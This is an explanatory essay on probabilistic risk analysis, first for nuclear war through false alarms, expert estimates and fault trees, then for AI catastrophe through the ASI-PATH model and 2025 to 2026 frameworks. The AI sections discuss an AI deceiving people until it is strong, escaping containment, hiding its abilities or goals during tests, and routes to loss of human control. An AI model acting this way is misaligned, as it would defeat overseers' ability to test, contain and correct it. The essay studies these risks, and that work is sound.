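Even the frequency of incidents is uncertain. Robert de Neufville, who did much of the work of finding them, called the list "a convenience sample" of publicly known events and said there was no clear line for how serious an incident had to be to count. Where the line falls greatly affects the count. The American records used in the 2013 model contain 999 display conferences from 1977 to 1983, while the list of 60 includes three American false alarms from those years.

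The researchers worked only in English, and the United States is more open about its nuclear history than Russia or China. Ten of the 15 false alarms listed were American, four were Soviet or Russian, and one was French. The list has no incidents from China's own nuclear program, which de Neufville attributed to the difficulty of learning about them.

Baum and colleagues also expect that they found a large share of the incidents involving conventional war but a small share of those involving nuclear terrorism. Their list includes only one plot to steal uranium, in Ukraine in 2015, but they note that an International Atomic Energy Agency database held at least 714 cases of theft or loss.

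The researchers found no incidents for two of the routes, unintended escalation of a proxy war and accidental detonation on foreign soil. The second gap seems to come from how they classified the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber at Thule, Greenland. They listed it under home soil, although Greenland is Danish territory.

### Why the dispute over near misses matters

A longer list would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the 59 incidents were the complete record and all equally dangerous. The zero-failure formula would put the mean chance of war at 1/61 per incident. There were about 0.82 incidents a year over 72 years, so the rate of war would be 0.82 × 1/61, or about 1.3% a year. This is almost the same as the 1 in 72 obtained by counting wars. With 200 incidents, the rate would be 1.4%, because the number of incidents nearly cancels out, as it does in Hellman's chain.

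A better estimate requires knowing how close the incidents came to war. Baum and colleagues cite two opposing views. Patricia Lewis and colleagues, in a 2014 report for the think tank Chatham House, argued that many incidents came quite close. Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War. The two sides can disagree about the danger even when they agree on what happened. In the 1979 alarm, for example, one technician's mistake put nuclear forces on alert, but sensor data revealed the mistake within minutes.

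The absence of nuclear war so far does little to settle how risky the incidents were. If the 59 incidents carried an average risk of 1% each, the rate of war would be about 0.8% a year, and the chance of getting through all of them without war would be 55%. If the average risk were 0.01%, the rate would be a hundred times lower and the chance would be 99.4%. The absence of war therefore favors the lower figure by less than two to one. It is strong evidence against an average risk of 10%, which would leave only a 0.2% chance of avoiding war.

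*Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a 2013 study in which Carl Lundgren put numbers on the Cold War's crises and calculated a 61% chance of nuclear war during the Cold War. For the Cuban missile crisis, Lundgren used 21.3%, the average of Bundy's estimate of 1% and the midpoint of Kennedy's range, though neither man believed that figure. Baum adds that many of the other inputs were Lundgren's personal estimates and that Lundgren gave no ranges for any of them.

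### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Russia's war in Ukraine brought this problem into public debate. In October 2022 some commentators put the chance of nuclear use at 10% to 25%. According to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, by Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery, Pavel Podvig objected that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so deriving a probability from it is meaningless. Baum replied that this was a criticism of frequentist methods, which infer a probability from how often similar events have happened. He preferred a Bayesian approach, which treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with new evidence.

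Podvig (2022) gave no probability in an article that month, *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat*, but argued that Russia was at least several steps from nuclear use. Russian officials would first change their rhetoric, which had not named Ukraine as a nuclear target. The military would then have to take warheads out of storage, which Western intelligence would probably notice. And Putin would have to order an attack meant to shock Ukraine into surrender, which would probably kill tens of thousands of people or more. This is much the same reasoning as in Hellman's chain.

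Nelson and Montgomery agreed with both men that past frequencies are no use for estimating the probability of nuclear war, but they doubted the Bayesian approach too. People with the same information can reach very different estimates, as Kennedy and Bundy did, and there is no way to decide which estimate is right. Leaders also make threats in public and often show restraint in private, so outsiders who update on what they can see will tend to overestimate the danger. Nelson and Montgomery recommended mapping the pathways to nuclear use and making them less likely, which is close to what Baum and colleagues had done in 2018.

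An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) went further, arguing that no estimate is valid without a large number of past cases. That standard is too strict, since it would also invalidate engineers' estimates of the chance of a kind of reactor failure that has never happened. The comparison with reactors is limited, though, because engineers can test valves and pumps but nobody can test how a president would respond to a nuclear warning.

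Single forecasts are also nearly impossible to check. In March 2022 de Neufville gave a 4% chance that nuclear use would kill at least one person by 1 July. It did not happen, but that outcome is consistent with a forecast of 0.1% as well as one of 4%.

The best argument for estimating the probability anyway is that decisions about disarmament and alert levels depend on comparing risks. Nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer but more destructive, and Baum points out that describing both effects cannot show which is larger. He once concluded that the risks favored rapid disarmament, but he wrote in *Reflections* that his own analysis no longer convinced him.

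### Asking experts instead

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested how far specialists agree. In 2024 its researchers held three workshops, on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 experts who completed the exercise included nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters with strong records. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. For each crisis, participants estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next. The thresholds included 100 more deaths, an adversary's nuclear alert, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region and US nuclear use. Participants could also allow for escalation that skipped steps.

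The researchers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works rather than to flaws in forecasting. Participants differed over the most likely pathways and over whether anyone could control a conflict after the first nuclear detonation. The results cannot be used directly in the 2018 model because the Carnegie researchers counted any nuclear detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, even a test in a remote area. The exercise pointed to two neglected ways to reduce the risk: making nuclear alerts less likely and easing the pressure to escalate after a first use.

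Forecasters with excellent records can disagree just as widely. The Carnegie researchers cite eight who in March 2022 estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

In *Reflections*, Baum argued that the main obstacle was how little policymakers used the analysis, rather than its quality, and he urged researchers to spend more effort on reaching them. But policymakers do act on probabilities. The Carnegie Endowment cites Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance of Putin ordering tactical nuclear strikes if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Fear of nuclear war apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that such concerns were partly why the US was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range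 weapons, and that even a rise in the risk from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious.

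## How was the method carried over to AI, and where does it stop fitting?

In 2017 Barrett and Baum published two works that apply fault trees to artificial superintelligence. The book chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, refers readers to the 2013 nuclear paper for the mathematics and an example of how to combine rates and probabilities. The journal article, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, cites the nuclear paper as an earlier use of fault trees. Barrett and Baum used its method but none of its estimates.

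They expected some readers to find superintelligence too new a risk to study with an established method. They agreed that the possibility of humans losing control to an AI is new, but argued that the danger still arises from people interacting with technology they have developed, as in other technological disasters.

### Six conditions and no probabilities

The article's model, ASI-PATH, deals with an AI that improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent and powerful enough to dominate the world. The top event is a global catastrophe caused by such an AI. An AND gate joins six conditions:

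1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People build an AI that can start the process, known as a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human efforts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any of the six conditions fails, this kind of catastrophe does not happen. Modest differences in the conditions' probabilities also change the total greatly. In an invented example, six conditions with a probability of 0.5 each give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, while six at 0.9 give 53%.

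Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have taken much more research. They did break some conditions down further. For example, their branch on human efforts to make the AI's goals safe covers three approaches to safety, each of which could fail in five ways and in either of two periods, giving 30 points of failure.

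Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some of the failures combine. Another version of the same branch groups safety measures into those built into the seed AI and those taken while it improves itself. If either group is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, both must fail before the goals become unsafe, and the gate is an AND. If safety requires both groups, one failure is enough, and the gate is an OR. They marked the gate "AND/OR?". If each group had a 50% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, the chance of unsafe goals would be 25% under AND and 75% under OR.

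A second "AND/OR?" gate joins four kinds of measure that developers might build into an AI before launching it. If each had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of failure at the gate would be 6% under AND, where all four must fail, and 94% under OR, where one failure is enough. The nuclear models also had uncertain inputs, but the modelers at least knew that a false alarm had to reach a country's leaders before the leaders could respond to it.

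### Putting numbers on a disagreement

The first numerical use of ASI-PATH came later in 2017. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, modeled a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed on three points:

- **Whether people could tell what an AI values.** Bostrom argued that an AI might behave cooperatively while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. Goertzel thought that keeping up such a deception would be too hard for an AI of less than human intelligence, so people would notice bad values in time.
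- **Whether people could give an AI good values.** Bostrom thought this very difficult, since simple goals are easier to program than human ones. Goertzel thought it harder than teaching an AI most other things, but not extraordinarily hard.
- **Whether an AI would acquire good values by itself.** Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though he allowed that people might find some of the results abhorrent.

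The researchers matched these disputes to the third, fourth and fifth conditions and set the probabilities of the other three to 1. They then estimated the probability that each man's argument implied, and weighted the arguments by how convincing they found each one.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
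| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the three weighted averages, 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's arguments alone give 51% and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Equal weights give 26%, which is close to 25% only because the researchers favored Goertzel on two points and Bostrom on the third.

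Baum and colleagues said they had made the estimates with little effort, mainly to illustrate the method. Some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and if both men were mistaken the answer could be almost anything from 0 to 1. They had also set the probability that someone would build a seed AI to 1, though they thought this far from certain. If it were 10%, the total would fall from 25% to 2.5%.

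The dispute over deception shows how much the result depends on assumptions the researchers made before using any expert judgment. They gave Bostrom's view a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognize faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. That reason has weakened as AI has advanced. Yet reversing the weights would raise the total probability only from 25% to 29%, because the researchers assumed that choosing one view over the other would change the containment estimate by ten percentage points.

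The researchers note that if superintelligent minds converge on shared values, an AI that starts with good values could drift toward bad ones. The calculation also leaves out this danger, because in the model convergence can only make catastrophe less likely.

### Could AI incidents replace false alarms?

The nuclear estimate started from the rate of false alarms, which occur many times a year and set off the same procedure each time. Most of the conditions in ASI-PATH are not recurring events, so they have no such rate. For example, superintelligence is either possible or it isn't, and in their chapter Barrett and Baum represent this as a single probability that it is possible.

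AI's closest equivalent to an alarm record is its incident databases, which collect reports of harm and malfunction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using such collections for ideas about what could go wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that data on past incidents can help check a risk model, but that little such data exists for new capabilities and new kinds of failure.

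Using these records as alarm rates would require a consistent definition of an incident, a known number of opportunities for one to occur, and a reason to think that type of incident could lead to catastrophe. A biased hiring tool and an AI that resists being shut down might both count as incidents, but they are different kinds of event and don't belong in a single rate. A rise in recorded incidents might also only reflect more users or better reporting.

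Even a perfect count of AI incidents would do little to improve the estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database lists 1,000 serious incidents in five years and no catastrophe. The zero-failure formula puts the mean chance of catastrophe at 1/1,002 per incident, or about 0.2 catastrophes a year at 200 incidents a year. If the database listed 10,000 incidents over the same five years, the annual figure would still be about 0.2. As in the nuclear calculations, the number of incidents cancels out, so the estimate depends on the length of the record. Because the AI record is short, the formula produces an alarming figure regardless of what the incidents were.

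Narrower records are more useful. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a test in which attackers get past a particular safety filter 30% of the time. An analyst could use that rate as partial evidence for one step in a fault tree if the test resembled real use.

### Four more assumptions that AI strains

The 2013 model followed a warning through a known chain of command, from sensor operators to the president. No comparable procedure establishes who would notice a dangerous AI, who would have the authority to stop it, and how long they would have. Some AI developers have policies that tie precautions to what their systems can do, but Wisakanto and colleagues object that these policies lack numerical thresholds and typically rely on the developers' own evaluations. An analyst would have to guess how staff, executives and regulators would act, and their responses could differ between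 companies or countries.

The nuclear model also depended on warning systems staying fairly stable, because it used alarm counts that were already decades old. AI developers release new models and retrain old ones far more often than states rebuild their warning systems, so a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modeling AI risk to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Touzet and colleagues conclude that analysts must keep updating any model of AI risk.

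The assumption of independence is also harder to defend for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, measure how often each fails and combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern neural network this way. The conditions in ASI-PATH may also share causes. Suppose a project is equally likely to be careful or rushed, and two safeguards each fail 10% of the time in a careful project and 90% of the time in a rushed one. Each safeguard fails half the time overall, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that both fail. The true figure is 41%, because the failures tend to happen together in rushed projects.

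An analyst could handle this by giving careful and rushed AI projects separate branches, as the nuclear model did for crises and calm periods. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event changes with another. With either method, someone still has to supply the conditional probabilities.

Unlike a faulty computer chip, an AI might try to fool the people testing it, and this weakens the zero-failure estimate in particular. A long run of safe trials is good evidence only if each trial fairly tested how the system would behave when it mattered. If an AI behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, another hundred good results add almost nothing. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk models may become less useful if AI systems routinely hide their abilities during tests. Human attackers are also a problem because they learn from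 their failures, so a failed attack may make the next one more likely to succeed.

### How good are the experts?

With so little data, most of the inputs would have to come from expert elicitation. In their chapter, Barrett and Baum accept that AI forecasts, even those made by experts, have often been substantially wrong. They propose that AI specialists help design the model and that specialists in technological forecasting estimate quantities such as how long a development usually takes. They also want forecasts to include intermediate steps that people can check along the way.

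Good procedure can reduce some of the errors in expert estimates. Many AI predictions give only a single date for a milestone, and Barrett and Baum suggest asking for a probability distribution instead. They also describe a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to calibrate their estimates and choosing a diverse panel so that individual biases average out.

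But averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. Touzet and colleagues warn that experts may overrate a risk because they have recently heard a lot about it, and a whole panel may share that error. Test questions also have limits, because an expert who is good at estimating how long a technology takes to develop may have no special insight into what goals a superintelligent AI would have. There are also no past cases to check the answer against.

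A narrower question may be easier to answer well. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray, one of their co-authors, in which cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that an AI could complete. The experts estimated how likely attackers with access to that AI would be to succeed at one step of an attack. This ties each estimate to a demonstrated ability, but the experts could still be wrong about what attackers would do with it.

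### Is the structure useful without numbers?

Barrett and Baum argued that the most useful product of a risk analysis is often the insight and discussion that come from building the model, even when data are too scarce for it to yield rigorous figures. The article on ASI-PATH therefore shows where five kinds of intervention could act, including review boards for risky research and funding for safety research.

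The best example is in the paper on Bostrom and Goertzel. Confining an AI, by restricting its contact with the outside world, should make containment less likely to fail. But Baum and colleagues point out that it could also limit what the AI learns about human values, and so make safe goals harder to achieve. Suppose confinement cuts the chance of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.5. The product is 0.2 either way, so confinement hasn't reduced the risk. Whatever the real probabilities, a developer should check for this side effect and perhaps counter it by including a good record of human decisions and ethical thinking inside the confined system.

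This defense is weaker where the structure itself is in doubt. A funder can reasonably back the most promising safety measure if one is enough, but neglecting any of them could be fatal if safety requires them all. The "AND/OR?" gates don't specify which is the case, although they do mark a question worth researching.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Wisakanto and colleagues responded to the lack of data by asking assessors for less precision. Their framework has assessors consider an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each danger, assessors trace a path to harm, then choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, most of which cover a factor of ten. They use test results where they exist and their own judgment elsewhere, and write down their reasoning. The result is a report card for one AI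 system, and the paper gives no overall probability of catastrophe. The researchers draw on methods from the nuclear power and aerospace industries. They cite other work by Barrett and by Baum, but neither ASI-PATH nor the nuclear war models.

The report card shows the highest risk level found, so that milder findings do not dilute a serious one. But this can hide risks that add up. Ten independent routes to the same harm, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, give a combined chance of about 1 in 100, which the highest single rating would not reflect.

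Touzet and colleagues reviewed methods and drew on the experience of five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, but made no estimate of their own. They mention ASI-PATH as an example of fault trees applied to AI. They mainly criticize researchers for usually describing routes to harm and estimating probabilities in separate projects. They also argue that probabilities alone should not be enough to show that a system is safe, since the fields they studied also require some fixed guarantees. The US Navy's submarine safety program, for instance, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. Developers cannot yet give comparable guarantees for AI because they do not fully understand how it works.

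A June 2026 preprint, which cites no GCRI work, came closest to a single overall estimate. It simulated six routes to a loss of human control over AI by 2070, giving each a starting probability and two or three barriers that might fail. For an AI that hides its real goals, the most likely values were a 20% starting probability and barrier failure rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, which multiply to 2.7%. Adding the six routes gave a median probability of 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. The inputs came from surveys, books and reports, and were often inferred where the source gave no figure.

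That range is far too narrow. Setting every input to its lowest permitted value gives about 4%, and setting every input to its highest gives about 30%. The simulation rarely came near either figure because it drew each input independently, so high and low values tended to cancel. But the same kind of alignment technique serves as a barrier on three of the six routes, so if it works worse than expected on one, it will probably do so on the others. The top of the 90% range is only 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 350 times in the 2013 nuclear model, even though that model had real alarm counts to draw on.
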